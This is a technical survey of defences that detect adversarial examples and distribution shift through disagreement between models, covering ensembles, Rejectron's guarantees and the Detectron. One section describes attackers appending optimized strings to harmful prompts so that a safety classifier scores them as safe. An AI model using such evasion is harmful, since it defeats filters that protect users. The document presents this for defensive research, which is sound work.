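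Attacks on the ensemble may have been easier to catch because the Carlini-Wagner attack worked on the sum of the networks' logits. That sum can be highest for dog because one network has a very large dog logit, even if the others still classify the image as cat, which would leave the vote split. Bagnall and colleagues had expected this attack to produce high agreement, and they did not explain the trade-off they saw between fooling the ensemble and avoiding detection.

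### Relying on differences that arise anyway

Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch*, relied on differences in architecture and did not change how the classifiers were trained. They argued that variants of a single network share most of its structure, so an attack built from its gradients will affect them similarly. On MNIST, they paired a convolutional network with a fully connected one. On CIFAR-10, they paired VGG16 with ResNet50, two convolutional networks of different designs with nearly equal test accuracies (92.5% and 92.0%).

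Monteiro and colleagues detect attacks with a support vector machine, a standard method for learning a boundary between two groups. It receives the class probabilities from both networks and learns from examples which combinations indicate an attack, instead of using a disagreement formula. To make the examples, they chose one of the two networks at random for each attacked image and increased the distortion until that network made a mistake. The detector was 91% to 93% accurate for each of the four gradient-based attacks on both datasets.

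The detector caught 91% of DeepFool images on both datasets, which Monteiro and colleagues compare with the 45.0% and 42.6% from Bagnall and colleagues. The comparison is unfair to the older method because Bagnall and colleagues ran DeepFool against all five of their networks at once, whereas the newer test targeted only one network of two. The false-alarm rates also differ. About half the images in the newer test were attacked, so 91% accuracy with 91% detection implies that the detector rejected roughly 9% of clean CIFAR-10 images, about twice the older rate.

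The set-up also helped the detector in two ways. An attack that stops at the first mistake barely crosses one network's decision boundary, so it is unlikely to cross another's. The clean images also came from the data Monteiro and colleagues had used to train the two networks, and the networks would agree on these more often than on new images. Each network misclassifies about 8% of new images, and the two disagree whenever only one is wrong.

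Monteiro and colleagues report that the detector was more than 90% accurate on attacks it had not seen during training, although detectors trained on blur or random noise generalized much less well.

A manufacturer that installs the same network in every car gives attackers a fixed target, which they can extract from a car they have bought. *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) proposes that each car make its own models after it leaves the factory. The car adds random amounts to the weights of the factory model, retrains the result on the original data, and repeats this to get as many models as it can run. The attacker may know the whole procedure but not the random numbers. If too few of the models agree on an image, the car treats it as an attack.

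Training a model from disturbed weights takes less training than starting from scratch. With the smallest disturbance that Song and colleagues tried, a CIFAR-10 network needed 11 passes through the training data instead of 44. Making twenty models to recognize German road signs took about 45 minutes on a small onboard computer.

To see whether the idea could work, they attacked a base model with the Carlini-Wagner method and tried the resulting images on new networks with the same architecture. The images fooled a new network 6.7% of the time on MNIST, 17.3% on CIFAR-10 and 7.2% on the road signs. They then trained twenty new networks and found that the twenty were not unanimous on 51% of the adversarial examples.

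The detector missed 49% of the attacks because all twenty networks gave the same answer, but that answer was right in 99.5% of those cases. Under Tramèr's definition, these correct answers count as successes even though the detector raised no alarm. Only about 0.25% of all the attacks made every network give the same wrong answer.

These numbers have limits. Song and colleagues used the mildest setting of the attack, and they found that transfer increased with distortion on CIFAR-10. They also trained the twenty networks from scratch. Networks retrained from slightly perturbed weights start close to the model under attack, so they may share more of its mistakes. Their CIFAR-10 base model was just under 80% accurate on validation data, and twenty such networks would often disagree about clean images too. A usable threshold would have to allow some disagreement, which would lower the detection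 rate.

### Why an attack on one model can fool another

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data, which any network trained on that data is likely to learn. If so, an example that fools one network may also fool a second. We would have little reason to expect this if adversarial examples were accidents of one network's weights.

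They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed change δ for every image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

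Suppose a feature for the overall shape of an animal has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, and the attacker can lower that correlation by 0.1 within the budget, leaving 0.7 in the worst case. A faint texture has a correlation of 0.3, but the attacker can lower it by 0.5, to −0.2, so the texture then points to the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues call features like this texture non-robust. Standard training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, so the network learns both robust and non-robust features.

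Their main experiment tests whether non-robust features are real. It has four steps:

1. Take a training image, for example of a dog, and pick a new class at random, for example cat.
2. Change the image slightly, within a small budget, until a standard network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the changed image "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on these images in the usual way, and test it on ordinary, unchanged images with their correct labels.

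To a person, the new training set looks like mislabelled photographs, but a network trained on it classifies ordinary test images well. The new labels were random, so the visible content of the images barely helped to predict them. The network must have learned patterns in the perturbations that also occur in real photographs of cats.

The visible content could still have helped the new network slightly, since the perturbation might make a dog look a little more like a cat. A second version of the experiment guards against this by relabelling each class in a fixed way, so that every dog is labelled a cat. A network that learned from visible features would then classify ordinary dogs as cats. In this version too, the new network learned enough from the perturbations to classify ordinary images much better than chance.

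This means that separately trained networks in an ensemble don't provide independent evidence. Different seeds don't change the patterns in the data, and a different architecture may not help much either. In a related experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set from the features of one standard network, and networks with other architectures also learned to classify ordinary images from it.

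Suppose an attack fools any given new network 17% of the time. If four new networks fail independently, the attack fools all four about 0.08% of the time. If the same faint patterns decide the outcome for every network, it fools all four 17% of the time. The transfer rate is the same in both scenarios, but a vote protects the system only in the first.

The errors of Song and colleagues' twenty networks were much closer to independent. The models in Bagnall and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ensemble seem closer to making the same errors when the attacker doesn't know about the ensemble, though its lenient threshold also hid some disagreements.

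Attack strength may account for part of the difference. For example, two networks might each add a visible feature to a weighted faint one, and answer cat when the total is positive and dog when it is negative. The faint feature has a weight of 1 in network A and 0.6 in network B, and both features equal 1 on a clean cat. An attack on A that pushes the faint feature to −1.1 brings A's total to −0.1 but leaves B's at 0.34, so the networks disagree. If the attack continues to −2, the totals are −1 and −0.2, and both answer dog. Only the stronger attack transfers to B, even though both networks rely on the same faint feature. In this example, disagreement works best against attacks that stop just past A's boundary, the kind that the Mahalanobis distance missed.

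### An objection to this account

The main objection is that some adversarial examples are bugs. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't use non-robust features. A network trained on those images with the wrong labels does not learn to classify ordinary images. So the relabelling experiment cannot show that all adversarial examples come from patterns in the data.

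Ilyas and colleagues concede this but reply that useful non-robust features are enough to keep models vulnerable unless training actively discourages their use. That seems right, but it is narrower than the claim in their title. They also admit that their definitions are looser than the intuition behind them, since the definitions would allow a useful non-robust feature to be a useful robust feature mixed with useless noise. They argue that their experiments rule this out, because a network trained on such mixtures would not have generalized.

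*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are really useful, given that Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from networks trained on labelled data.

How well disagreement works for detection depends on how many attacks exploit flaws peculiar to one network rather than features that networks share. Attacks on peculiar flaws should not transfer, so disagreement should catch them, but it misses attacks on shared features. Attackers can also try their images on other networks first and keep the ones that transfer, or optimize against several networks at once.

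### Disagreement between safety classifiers

The same idea applies to text. Companies that deploy language models often screen prompts with a safety classifier, a smaller model that estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful. An attacker can automatically search for text that, when added to a harmful prompt, makes the classifier score it as safe. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested whether a second classifier would expose such prompts.

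The target was a classifier based on DeBERTa, a language model built to analyse text rather than generate it. Leong attacked it with 100 prompts. Afterwards, 49 had a harm score below 0.5, the limit for passing, though two of these had been below it before the attack. Leong then scored the 49 prompts with three other classifiers and raised an alarm when the gap between the target's score and the second classifier's exceeded the 95th percentile of that gap on clean inputs.

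The main comparison used Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, as the second model. Disagreement between the two models flagged 37 of the 49 optimized strings (75.5%). When Leong added random strings of the same length to the same prompts, it flagged 6 of 49 (12.2%). The average gap between the two models' scores was 0.784 for optimized strings and 0.213 for random ones. Odd-looking text alone therefore doesn't explain most of the detections.

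However, part of the difference comes from how Leong selected the prompts. Leong chose the 49 optimized prompts because the target had scored them as safe, but didn't select the random strings that way. The alarm responds to any mistake by the target that Llama Guard doesn't share, so it would also have gone off if the target had wrongly passed a harmful prompt with no attack and Llama Guard had scored it as harmful.

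The results for other pairs support this reading. Four classifiers make six pairs, three of which include the target. The gap differed significantly between optimized and random strings in all three of those pairs, but not in the other three (p = 0.32, 0.72 and 0.86). This suggests that the strings affect the targeted classifier's score differently from the others', though 49 prompts are too few to rule out an effect in the pairs without the target. The comparison has to include the model under attack, because disagreement between two classifiers that weren't targeted would reveal little.

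Leong found no clear benefit from mixing architectures, contrary to what Monteiro and colleagues argue. The best second classifier, Text-Moderation, belonged to the same family as the target and exposed 46 of the 49 attacks. The test used only four models, however, so it could easily have missed a real advantage. Using Text-Moderation and Llama Guard together exposed 48 of the 49. But if each classifier raises false alarms on 5% of clean inputs, the two together raise them on between 5% and 10%, and Leong didn't tighten the thresholds to compensate.

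The 12 attacks that Llama Guard missed are more likely due to it already rating some of the harmful prompts as safe than to transfer. In a separate test, none of 50 strings that had fooled the target pushed Llama Guard's score across its limit, although that result is consistent with a true transfer rate of up to about 7%. Leong saw harmful prompts rated as safe before the attack in another test, which used several versions of a larger DeBERTa classifier as second models. After the attack, 14 of their 40 scores were below the limit, but 12 of those had already been below it.

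## What does training a model to disagree guarantee?

An ensemble trained in advance may or may not disagree on a given test input. A defender can instead wait for the input and then train a second model to disagree with the base model on it. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) built a selective classifier on this idea in *Beyond Perturbations* and proved error bounds that hold even against an attacker who knows the whole method.

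If the second model fits the training data as well as the base model does but gives the test input a different label, the training data don't determine which label is right, so the classifier should reject the input. If no such model exists, every model that fits the training data equally well agrees with the base model on that input. The base model's label must then be right, provided that some model of the same kind labels every input correctly.

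### Errors on test inputs and rejections of normal ones

Let P be the distribution of the training inputs and Q the distribution of the test inputs, which may differ from P in any way. There are two labels, and the base model f assigns one of them to each input. The selective classifier gives f's label to every input it accepts. Two rates describe its performance:

- err_Q is the probability that it accepts an input from Q and gives it the wrong label.
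- rej_P is the probability that it rejects an input from P.

A method "PQ-learns" a class of models if it can keep rej_P + err_Q below any chosen tolerance α, with probability at least 1 − δ, given enough training and test inputs. It has to do so for every P and Q and for every true labelling rule in the class. (Goldwasser and colleagues write ε for the tolerance, but here ε is the perturbation budget.)

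The definition bounds the sum because either rate alone is easy to bring to zero, by rejecting everything or by accepting everything.

The definition limits rejections on P because no method can guarantee few rejections on Q. If every test input is of a kind that never appeared in training, the classifier may have to reject them all. But limiting rejections on P also limits rejections of familiar kinds of test inputs. For inputs that are at most ten times as common under Q as under P, the share rejected is at most ten times rej_P.

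The error err_Q is a share of all test inputs, not just the accepted ones, so a classifier that rejects 98% of test inputs and mislabels half of the rest has an err_Q of only 1%.

### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, takes n labelled training inputs, n unlabelled test inputs and the tolerance α. It also needs a training procedure that always finds the model in the class with the fewest errors on a given dataset.

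1. Train the base model f on the training data.
2. Build a new dataset from n + 1 copies of each training input, with f's label, and one copy of each test input not yet rejected, with the opposite of f's label.
3. Train a model g on this dataset.
4. Compute g's score. This is the share of test inputs on which g contradicts f, leaving out those already rejected, minus n + 1 times the share of training inputs on which g contradicts f.
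5. If the score is above α, reject every input on which f and g differ and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Because of the copies, contradicting f on one training input lowers the score by (n + 1)/n, while contradicting it on every test input raises the score by at most 1. The best g therefore agrees with f on all the training inputs whenever f fits them perfectly. Each round rejects more than a fraction α of the test inputs, so the algorithm stops after fewer than 1/α rounds.

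### A threshold classifier by hand

Consider an invented example in which each input is a single number, and each model outputs 1 if the input is at or above its threshold and 0 otherwise. The training inputs 1 and 2 have label 0, and 8 and 9 have label 1. Any threshold above 2 and up to 8 fits these data. Suppose training gives f a threshold of 5, so it labels the test inputs 1.5, 6, 8.5 and 9.5 as 0, 1, 1 and 1. Only 6 lies in the gap between the classes. The tolerance α is 0.1.

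With n = 4, the new dataset contains five copies of each training input. These are the scores of some candidates for g:

| Threshold of g | Contradicts f on test inputs | Contradicts f on training inputs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (same as f) | none | none | 0 |
| 7 | 6 | none | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 8.7 | 6, 8.5 | 8 | 2/4 − 5 × 1/4 = −0.75 |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1/4 − 5 × 1/4 = −1 |
| 10 | 6, 8.5, 9.5 | 8, 9 | 3/4 − 5 × 2/4 = −1.75 |

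A threshold of 7 gives the highest possible score. That score is above 0.1, so the classifier rejects every input from 5 up to but not including 7, where f and g differ. In the second round, every threshold that fits the training data gives the three remaining test inputs the same labels as f. The best score is now 0, so the algorithm stops.

Rejectron never determines the true label of 6. f labels 6 correctly if the true threshold is 4 and incorrectly if it is 6.5.

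Some batches need more than one rejection. If the batch contained 3 instead of 1.5, a threshold of 7 would contradict f on 6 but not on 3, and a threshold of 2.5 would contradict f on 3 but not on 6. No single threshold contradicts f on both, so the algorithm would need another round.

Whether the classifier rejects an input also depends on the rest of the batch. If 6 were the only input in the gap among 1,000 test inputs, the best score would be 0.001, and the classifier would accept it. If an attacker filled half the batch with copies of 6, the score would be 0.5, and the classifier would reject them all. Goldwasser and colleagues insist on using the test inputs because, if a classifier fixes its rejection rule in advance and accepts even one mislabelled input, an attacker can send that input repeatedly and push the error rate to 100%.

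### Why the guarantee holds

The bound on errors relies on the assumption that the true labelling rule belongs to the class of models. Since the true rule also fits the training data perfectly, it is a candidate for g. Suppose the inputs that f mislabels, and that haven't yet been rejected, make up more than a share α of the test batch. The true rule contradicts f on exactly those inputs and on no training input, so its score is above α and the algorithm can't stop yet. When the algorithm does stop, the accepted inputs that f mislabels therefore make up at most a share α of the batch.

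This holds for test inputs from any source, whether or not an attack transfers between models. An attack on features that all trained networks share may fool a whole ensemble, but the true rule still disagrees with f on the attacked inputs.

Rejectron should rarely reject fresh inputs from P, because they resemble the training inputs, which it never rejects. To bound how often it does, we can pool n training inputs with n fresh ones and split the pool at random into a training half and a fresh half. If a fixed rule rejects k inputs in the pool, the chance that all k fall in the fresh half is at most 1/2^k.

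But Rejectron picks its rule after seeing the data, so the proof multiplies this chance by the number of rules it could have picked. That number depends on the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the models in the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have d = 1, because no threshold labels the input 3 as 1 and the input 6 as 0. After T rounds, there are at most (2n)^(d(T+1)) possible rules.

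### How much data the theorem needs

Setting the tolerance to balance errors against rejections gives

α* = √(2d log₂(2n) / n) + log₂(1/δ) / n

With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier mislabels at most a share α* of the test batch and rejects at most a share α* of normal inputs. With δ = 1%, the formula gives these values:

| VC dimension | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
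| 1 | 15.5% | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 47.5% | 17.0% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | over 100% | over 100% | 20.5% |

These bounds apply to the batch that the algorithm used. A second theorem covers future inputs from Q and has larger constants. For d = 1 and n = 10,000, it limits rejections of normal inputs to 9.5% and errors to 19.0%.

The bound requires far too much data to be useful for images. A linear classifier for two classes of CIFAR-10-sized images has 3,072 weights and a constant, which gives it a VC dimension of 3,073. With the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, the bound is over 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Lowering it to 5% would take about 66 million training images and as many test images.

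The bound shrinks roughly with √(d/n), so halving it takes about four times as much data. In ordinary learning, where P and Q are the same, the error shrinks roughly with d/n, so halving it takes about twice as much. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can avoid needing this extra data.

In one instance of their construction, training inputs are equally likely to be any of 80,000 integers, and test inputs any of the first 400. The true label is 1 for two unknown integers among those 400 and 0 for the rest. A sample of 10,000 training inputs contains only about 47 of the 400. The classifier can either reject the other 353, which make up 0.44% of normal inputs, or label them all 0 and mislabel 0.44% of test inputs on average. Without the shift, labelling them 0 would cause errors on only 0.002% of inputs. More unlabelled test inputs wouldn't help, because they don't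 show which two integers have label 1.

### What the attacker may know and change

In the PQ setting, the attacker chooses Q knowing the true labelling rule, the algorithm and P, but not the trained base model. The test inputs are then random draws from Q.

The table above comes from a harsher setting, which Goldwasser and colleagues call transductive. The defender first trains f, and n fresh inputs are drawn from P. The attacker sees these inputs, the training data, f, the true rule and the algorithm, and may replace any number of the fresh inputs with anything. The defender then runs Rejectron on the altered batch. The rejection bound applies to the fresh inputs as they were before the attack, so it also limits how many untouched inputs the classifier rejects.

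Rejectron is deterministic, so the attacker can work out in advance which inputs it will reject. The theorem's guarantee therefore covers adaptive attacks, and it holds however far the attacker's replacement inputs are from the originals. Adversarial examples are a special case in which each replacement stays close to the original and keeps its true label. Practical defences that train on test inputs have no such proof, and *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) reports that attackers have already broken one of them.

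The theorem doesn't limit how many altered inputs the classifier rejects, and Montasser notes that the classifier might even reject everything in the batch. Rejecting the whole batch counts as a success under Tramèr's definition, but it would also suit an attacker who only wants the system to stop answering.

A more serious limitation for detection is that the theorem bounds only the rate of errors. With d = 1 and n = 10,000, it allows about 540 wrong answers in the batch, so an attacker who needs only one may still succeed. The defender could forbid all errors in the batch by setting α below 1/n. But the bound on the rejection rate, roughly 2d log₂(2n) / (αn), would then be far above 100%, so it would not limit rejections at all.

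### The experiments

Goldwasser and colleagues ran small tests on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. They trained on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters and used two test sets of 48,000 images each. Half of each test set was ordinary lower-case letters. In the natural test set, the other half was capitals. For the adversarial test set, they took one image of each letter, chosen because the base model already misclassified it, and made 3,000 versions of it, each with one pixel changed by at most 4 steps out of 256.

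The experiments tested URejectron rather than Rejectron itself. URejectron is a related algorithm that ignores the labels and looks for pairs of models that agree on training inputs but disagree on test inputs. The experiments also simplified it to a single round, which meant training a model to tell training images from test images and rejecting the images that looked most like test images. With a suitable threshold, this method rejected few normal letters and made few errors on the test letters it accepted.

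They compared it with SelectiveNet, a network that learns from training data alone when to abstain. SelectiveNet had an error rate of 0.81% on the natural test set and 76.78% on the adversarial one. The second figure probably covers only the altered copies in the adversarial set. It can't be right for the whole set, because SelectiveNet rejected only 24% of the images, so at least a third of those it accepted were ordinary letters, which it almost never got wrong.

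The comparison supports the argument for looking at the test inputs, because thousands of near-identical images are easy to spot in a batch. But it is weak evidence about adversarial examples. The base model misclassified the eight original images before they were modified, and an attacker who used varied images would be harder to spot. The tests also didn't include a gradient-based attack such as PGD.

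Telling training inputs from test inputs is also not enough in general. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) gives a counterexample in which each model is a straight line through the origin that separates label 1 from label 0. Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with opposite labels, and the test inputs are (0, 1) and (0, −1). A line through the origin always puts opposite points on opposite sides, so it can't separate the training inputs from the test inputs. The classifier still has to reject the test inputs, because a search for contradictions immediately finds two nearly vertical lines, tilted in opposite directions, that agree on both training inputs but disagree on both test inputs.

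### When no model fits every label

The proof assumes that the true rule is in the class and matches every training label. This is a strong assumption for adversarial examples, because the true rule has to be right about altered images as well as clean ones. The class must therefore contain a perfectly robust classifier, even though nobody has to find it.

Small departures from this assumption greatly weaken what can be guaranteed. Suppose the best model in the class disagrees with a share η of the labels, both in training and at test time. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can then guarantee an expected total of errors and rejections below √(η/8), which is 3.5% for η = 1%. Their guarantee for Rejectron is much weaker. Even with unlimited data, it allows an error rate of 2√(2η) + 2η and a rejection rate of 4√(2η), which are 30% and 57% for η = 1%. The defender also has to know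 η to set the number of copies in step 2.

To see why noise does so much damage, suppose 14 rare kinds of input each make up 0.5% of the training data, always with label 0. The correct label for one of these kinds is 1, so only 0.5% of the training labels are wrong. At test time, an attacker sends only these 14 kinds, in equal numbers. Rejecting them all means rejecting 7% of normal inputs, and accepting them with label 0 means misclassifying one in 14 of the attacker's inputs, also about 7%.

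Purely random noise is less harmful. If each training label is wrong with some probability below one half, the defender can use extra labelled data to correct the labels and then run Rejectron as usual. But the amount of extra data needed grows with n².

### When training misses a contradiction

Rejectron also assumes perfect training in every round. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, point out that finding the model with the fewest errors is NP-hard even for very simple classes, so probably no fast algorithm always succeeds. The algorithm in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* needs only a weaker procedure that tolerates noise in one of the two labels.

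The difficulty extends beyond Rejectron. Klivans and colleagues note that PQ-learning linear classifiers is at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory. They also prove that accepting or rejecting the whole test set at once would be no easier. To get around this, they let the learner request the true labels of inputs of its choice before the test set arrives.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) avoids the perfect training procedure by assuming that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian. There is no reason to think that photographs follow such a distribution. The method also tolerates some wrong labels. If one model is wrong about 1% of labels both in training and at test time, and the defender allows 10% of normal inputs to be rejected, the method limits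 errors to about 21%.

A defender working with images would have to rely on ordinary gradient training, which may fail to find a contradicting model even when one exists. Rejectron would then stop too early and accept inputs it should have rejected, and the defender could not detect this failure from its output.

### Models that can contradict anything

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, list three obstacles to using Rejectron in practice. It handles only two labels. Its datasets grow with the square of the number of training examples, so 50,000 training images would mean about 2.5 billion examples in each round. The most important obstacle, in their view, is that nothing in the algorithm controls overfitting.

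The threshold example shows why overfitting matters. Suppose the class contained every function of a number instead of only thresholds. A model g could then agree with f on 1, 2, 8 and 9 and contradict it on 1.5, 6, 8.5 and 9.5. Its score would be 1, and the classifier would reject the whole batch in the first round, including 1.5, which lies between two training inputs with the same label. It would do the same to a batch of entirely normal inputs. The VC dimension of this class is infinite, so the theorem doesn't limit how many inputs the classifier rejects, and the bound on errors still holds only because the classifier accepts nothing.

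A large neural network comes close to this extreme. It can often fit its training set while also learning the wrong labels for a modest number of extra images, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. The existence of a network that disagrees is therefore not evidence of an attack, so Ginsberg and colleagues compare how much disagreement networks can learn on the test inputs with how much they can learn on fresh normal ones.

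## How is disagreement training done with neural networks, and what has it detected?

Ginsberg and colleagues turned that comparison into the Detectron, a statistical test for harmful covariate shift. Covariate shift means that the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs, while the right label for any given input stays the same. The shift is harmful if the base model no longer generalizes to the new inputs, which is not always the case. For example, a small network they trained on handwritten digits rotated by 0 to 80 degrees was about as accurate at 85 degrees as within that range, so an alarm at 85 degrees would only be a nuisance.

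The Detectron trains constrained disagreement classifiers (CDCs). A CDC has the same architecture and training procedure as the base model and is about as accurate on new normal inputs, but it disagrees with the base model on as many of the chosen test inputs as it can. The Detectron raises an alarm if the CDCs disagree with the base model much more often on the test inputs than on normal inputs.

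### A loss that rewards disagreement

With two classes, training a model to disagree only takes flipped labels, as in Rejectron. With more classes, there are several ways to disagree. The obvious objective is to push the probability of the base model's label towards zero by minimizing its logarithm. But that logarithm has no lower limit, so training is unstable. Ginsberg and colleagues instead minimize the disagreement cross-entropy:

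loss(x) = −(1/(N − 1)) Σ log g_c(x), summed over every class c except f(x)

N is the number of classes, f(x) is the base model's label, and g_c(x) is the probability that the new model g gives to class c. This is the ordinary training loss, except that the target spreads the probability evenly over all classes other than f(x).

Suppose there are three classes, the base model predicts class 1, and the new model gives the classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The loss is −½ (log 0.5 + log 0.3), or about 0.95. The 0.2 doesn't appear in the sum, but it matters, because lowering it leaves more probability for the other two classes. Some other predictions for comparison:

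| Probabilities for classes 1, 2, 3 | Contradicts the base model? | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | no | 2.30 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | tie | 1.10 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | yes | 0.95 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | yes | 0.69 |
| 0.05, 0.9, 0.05 | yes | 1.55 |

The lowest possible loss is log(N − 1), here 0.69. Ginsberg and colleagues prove that any prediction that still favours the base model's label has a loss of at least log N, here 1.10, so a loss under 1.10 guarantees a contradiction. A prediction can also contradict the base model and have a loss above 1.10. The last prediction in the table contradicts it very clearly, but has a higher loss than a three-way tie because it gives class 3 almost no probability.

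Training on this loss therefore moves g away from the base model's label without moving it towards the true one, so a contradiction can show that a label is doubtful but not which label is right. If an attack makes the base model call a cat a dog, the loss falls equally whether g shifts probability to horse or to cat.

### Keeping the training data first

The full objective adds the ordinary loss on the labelled training data to 1/(|Q| + 1) times the disagreement loss on the test inputs, where |Q| is the number of test inputs. With 50 test images, the weight is 1/51, so disagreeing on all 50 counts for 0.98, slightly less than one correct answer on a training image. Ginsberg and colleagues report that the weight needed no tuning. Rejectron gives the training data the same priority by using many copies of the training inputs.

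The counting argument is exact when answers are counted as right or wrong, but gradient training minimizes a loss instead, and the weight doesn't stop a large network from overfitting. When Ginsberg and colleagues kept training their CDCs, the CDCs eventually disagreed with the base model on nearly every image, shifted or not, so a test based on the disagreement rate could no longer detect a shift.

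Early stopping deals with this. Each CDC starts from the base model's weights and trains for at most ten passes through the data (on CIFAR-10), stopping sooner if accuracy on held-out normal images falls by more than five percentage points. The reasoning is that g can contradict a correct label on an ordinary image only by learning something false, which should also cause mistakes on similar held-out images. If the test images differ from the held-out ones in some way, g can learn to treat only the test images differently, and its held-out accuracy may not fall.

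In one experiment with 100 test images, the gap between the disagreement rates on shifted and normal images was widest after about 50 training batches, but ten batches were enough to tell shifted test sets from normal ones almost perfectly. As a rough guide, Ginsberg and colleagues suggest stopping when CDCs disagree with the base model on about half of normal inputs.

### Turning disagreement into a test

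One CDC may miss some possible disagreements, so the Detectron trains up to five in sequence. Each new CDC is trained to disagree with the original model only on the test inputs where no earlier CDC has disagreed. The disagreement rate is the share of test inputs on which at least one CDC disagrees with the original model. If the first CDC disagrees on 12 of 50 images, the second on 5 of the remaining 38, the third on 2 more and the others on none, the rate is 19/50, or 38%.

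To judge whether 38% is suspicious, the defender compares it with the rates for normal images. The defender repeats the whole procedure 100 times on random sets of normal images that the base model has never seen, with the same set size and settings, and uses the 95th percentile of the resulting rates as the threshold. The defender can do this before deployment because it requires no test inputs.

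There is a cleaner design, which trains a CDC on half the test inputs and measures disagreement on the other half. Ginsberg and colleagues prove a result for it. If there is no shift, the chance that g contradicts f more often on n unseen test inputs than on n unseen normal ones is at most

½ (1 − C(2n, n)/4ⁿ)

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n. For n = 10 the limit is 41%, and a true probability above it would prove that the distribution had shifted. But the Detectron has to work with as few as ten test inputs, and splitting them would leave five to measure. So it measures disagreement on the same inputs that its CDCs trained on. The theorem doesn't cover that, and the control of false alarms comes from the calibration runs instead.

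A second version of the test uses entropy. It averages the probabilities from the base model and all the CDCs for each input, computes the entropy of the average, and compares the spread of these entropies with the spread in the calibration runs. This detects inputs on which the CDCs became much less confident without changing their predicted class.

### What the Detectron detected

All the shifts in the main experiments were natural. Nobody had altered an input to fool a model.

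- CIFAR-10.1 is a set of 2,000 newly collected photographs in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. They look much the same, but the base model's accuracy fell from 87% to 77%.
- Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph-node tissue, some with cancer. The base model trained on images from three hospitals and was 93% accurate on them, but only 81% accurate on images from another hospital with different equipment.
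- UCI Heart Disease contains patient records. Models trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary did worse on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach.

The next table gives the percentage of shifted test sets that each method flagged, out of 100 random sets of each size. The threshold allows false alarms on 5% of normal sets. The three figures in each cell are for sets of 10, 20 and 50 inputs.

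| Method | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | 23 / 40 / 74 | 10 / 11 / 13 | 2 / 0 / 32 |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 33 / 52 / 68 | 14 / 26 / 82 | 13 / 32 / 64 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 5 / 3 / 4 | 16 / 40 / 89 | 11 / 36 / 66 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37 / 54 / 83 | 97 / 100 / 96 | 24 / 57 / 82 |
| Detectron, entropy | 35 / 56 / 92 | 97 / 100 / 100 | 45 / 88 / 100 |

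The networks in the ordinary ensembles differ only in their random seeds. On Camelyon17, with 50 images, their disagreement detected the shift 13% of the time, against 96% for the Detectron's disagreement rate. This is the best evidence here that retraining on the test inputs improves detection, because both methods count contradictions and differ mainly in when and for what purpose the other models are trained.

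The advantage is much smaller on CIFAR-10.1. The Detectron flagged 37% of the sets of ten images and the ensemble flagged 33%, each with a standard error of about five points. The heart-disease comparison is uneven because the Detectron used boosted decision trees, while the ensembles and the Mahalanobis distance used a small neural network. Another method, which trains a classifier to tell the test inputs from normal ones, used the same kind of trees as the Detectron and flagged 98% of the sets of 50 records. The Detectron's entropy version beat that rate, but its disagreement version didn't.

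Ginsberg and colleagues also found that, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, the base model's accuracy on the images that no CDC contradicted rose as they added CDCs. The early CDCs therefore tended to contradict the base model on images it had got wrong, so the rate gives some information about individual images as well as about the set.

### One model for each arbitrary label

Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022) designed ensembles with regularized disagreement (ERD) to detect inputs from classes that the base model has never seen. ERD gives each input a score. In their example in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, a hospital collects a week's unlabelled X-rays, some of which show a new disease.

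ERD picks several of the base model's labels. For each one, it fine-tunes a copy of the base model on the correctly labelled training set plus the whole unlabelled set, with that label given to every unlabelled image. Suppose the base model classifies images as cats, dogs or horses, and the unlabelled images include foxes. One copy trains with all the unlabelled images labelled as cats, and another with them all labelled as dogs.

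The label "cat" on an ordinary dog conflicts with all the correctly labelled dogs in the training set, and networks tend to fit such wrong labels late in training. The foxes have no correctly labelled counterparts, so the network fits "cat" on them much sooner. If training stops between these two points, both copies still label dogs correctly, but one labels a fox "cat" and the other labels it "dog". ERD stops training when accuracy on held-out normal images is highest.

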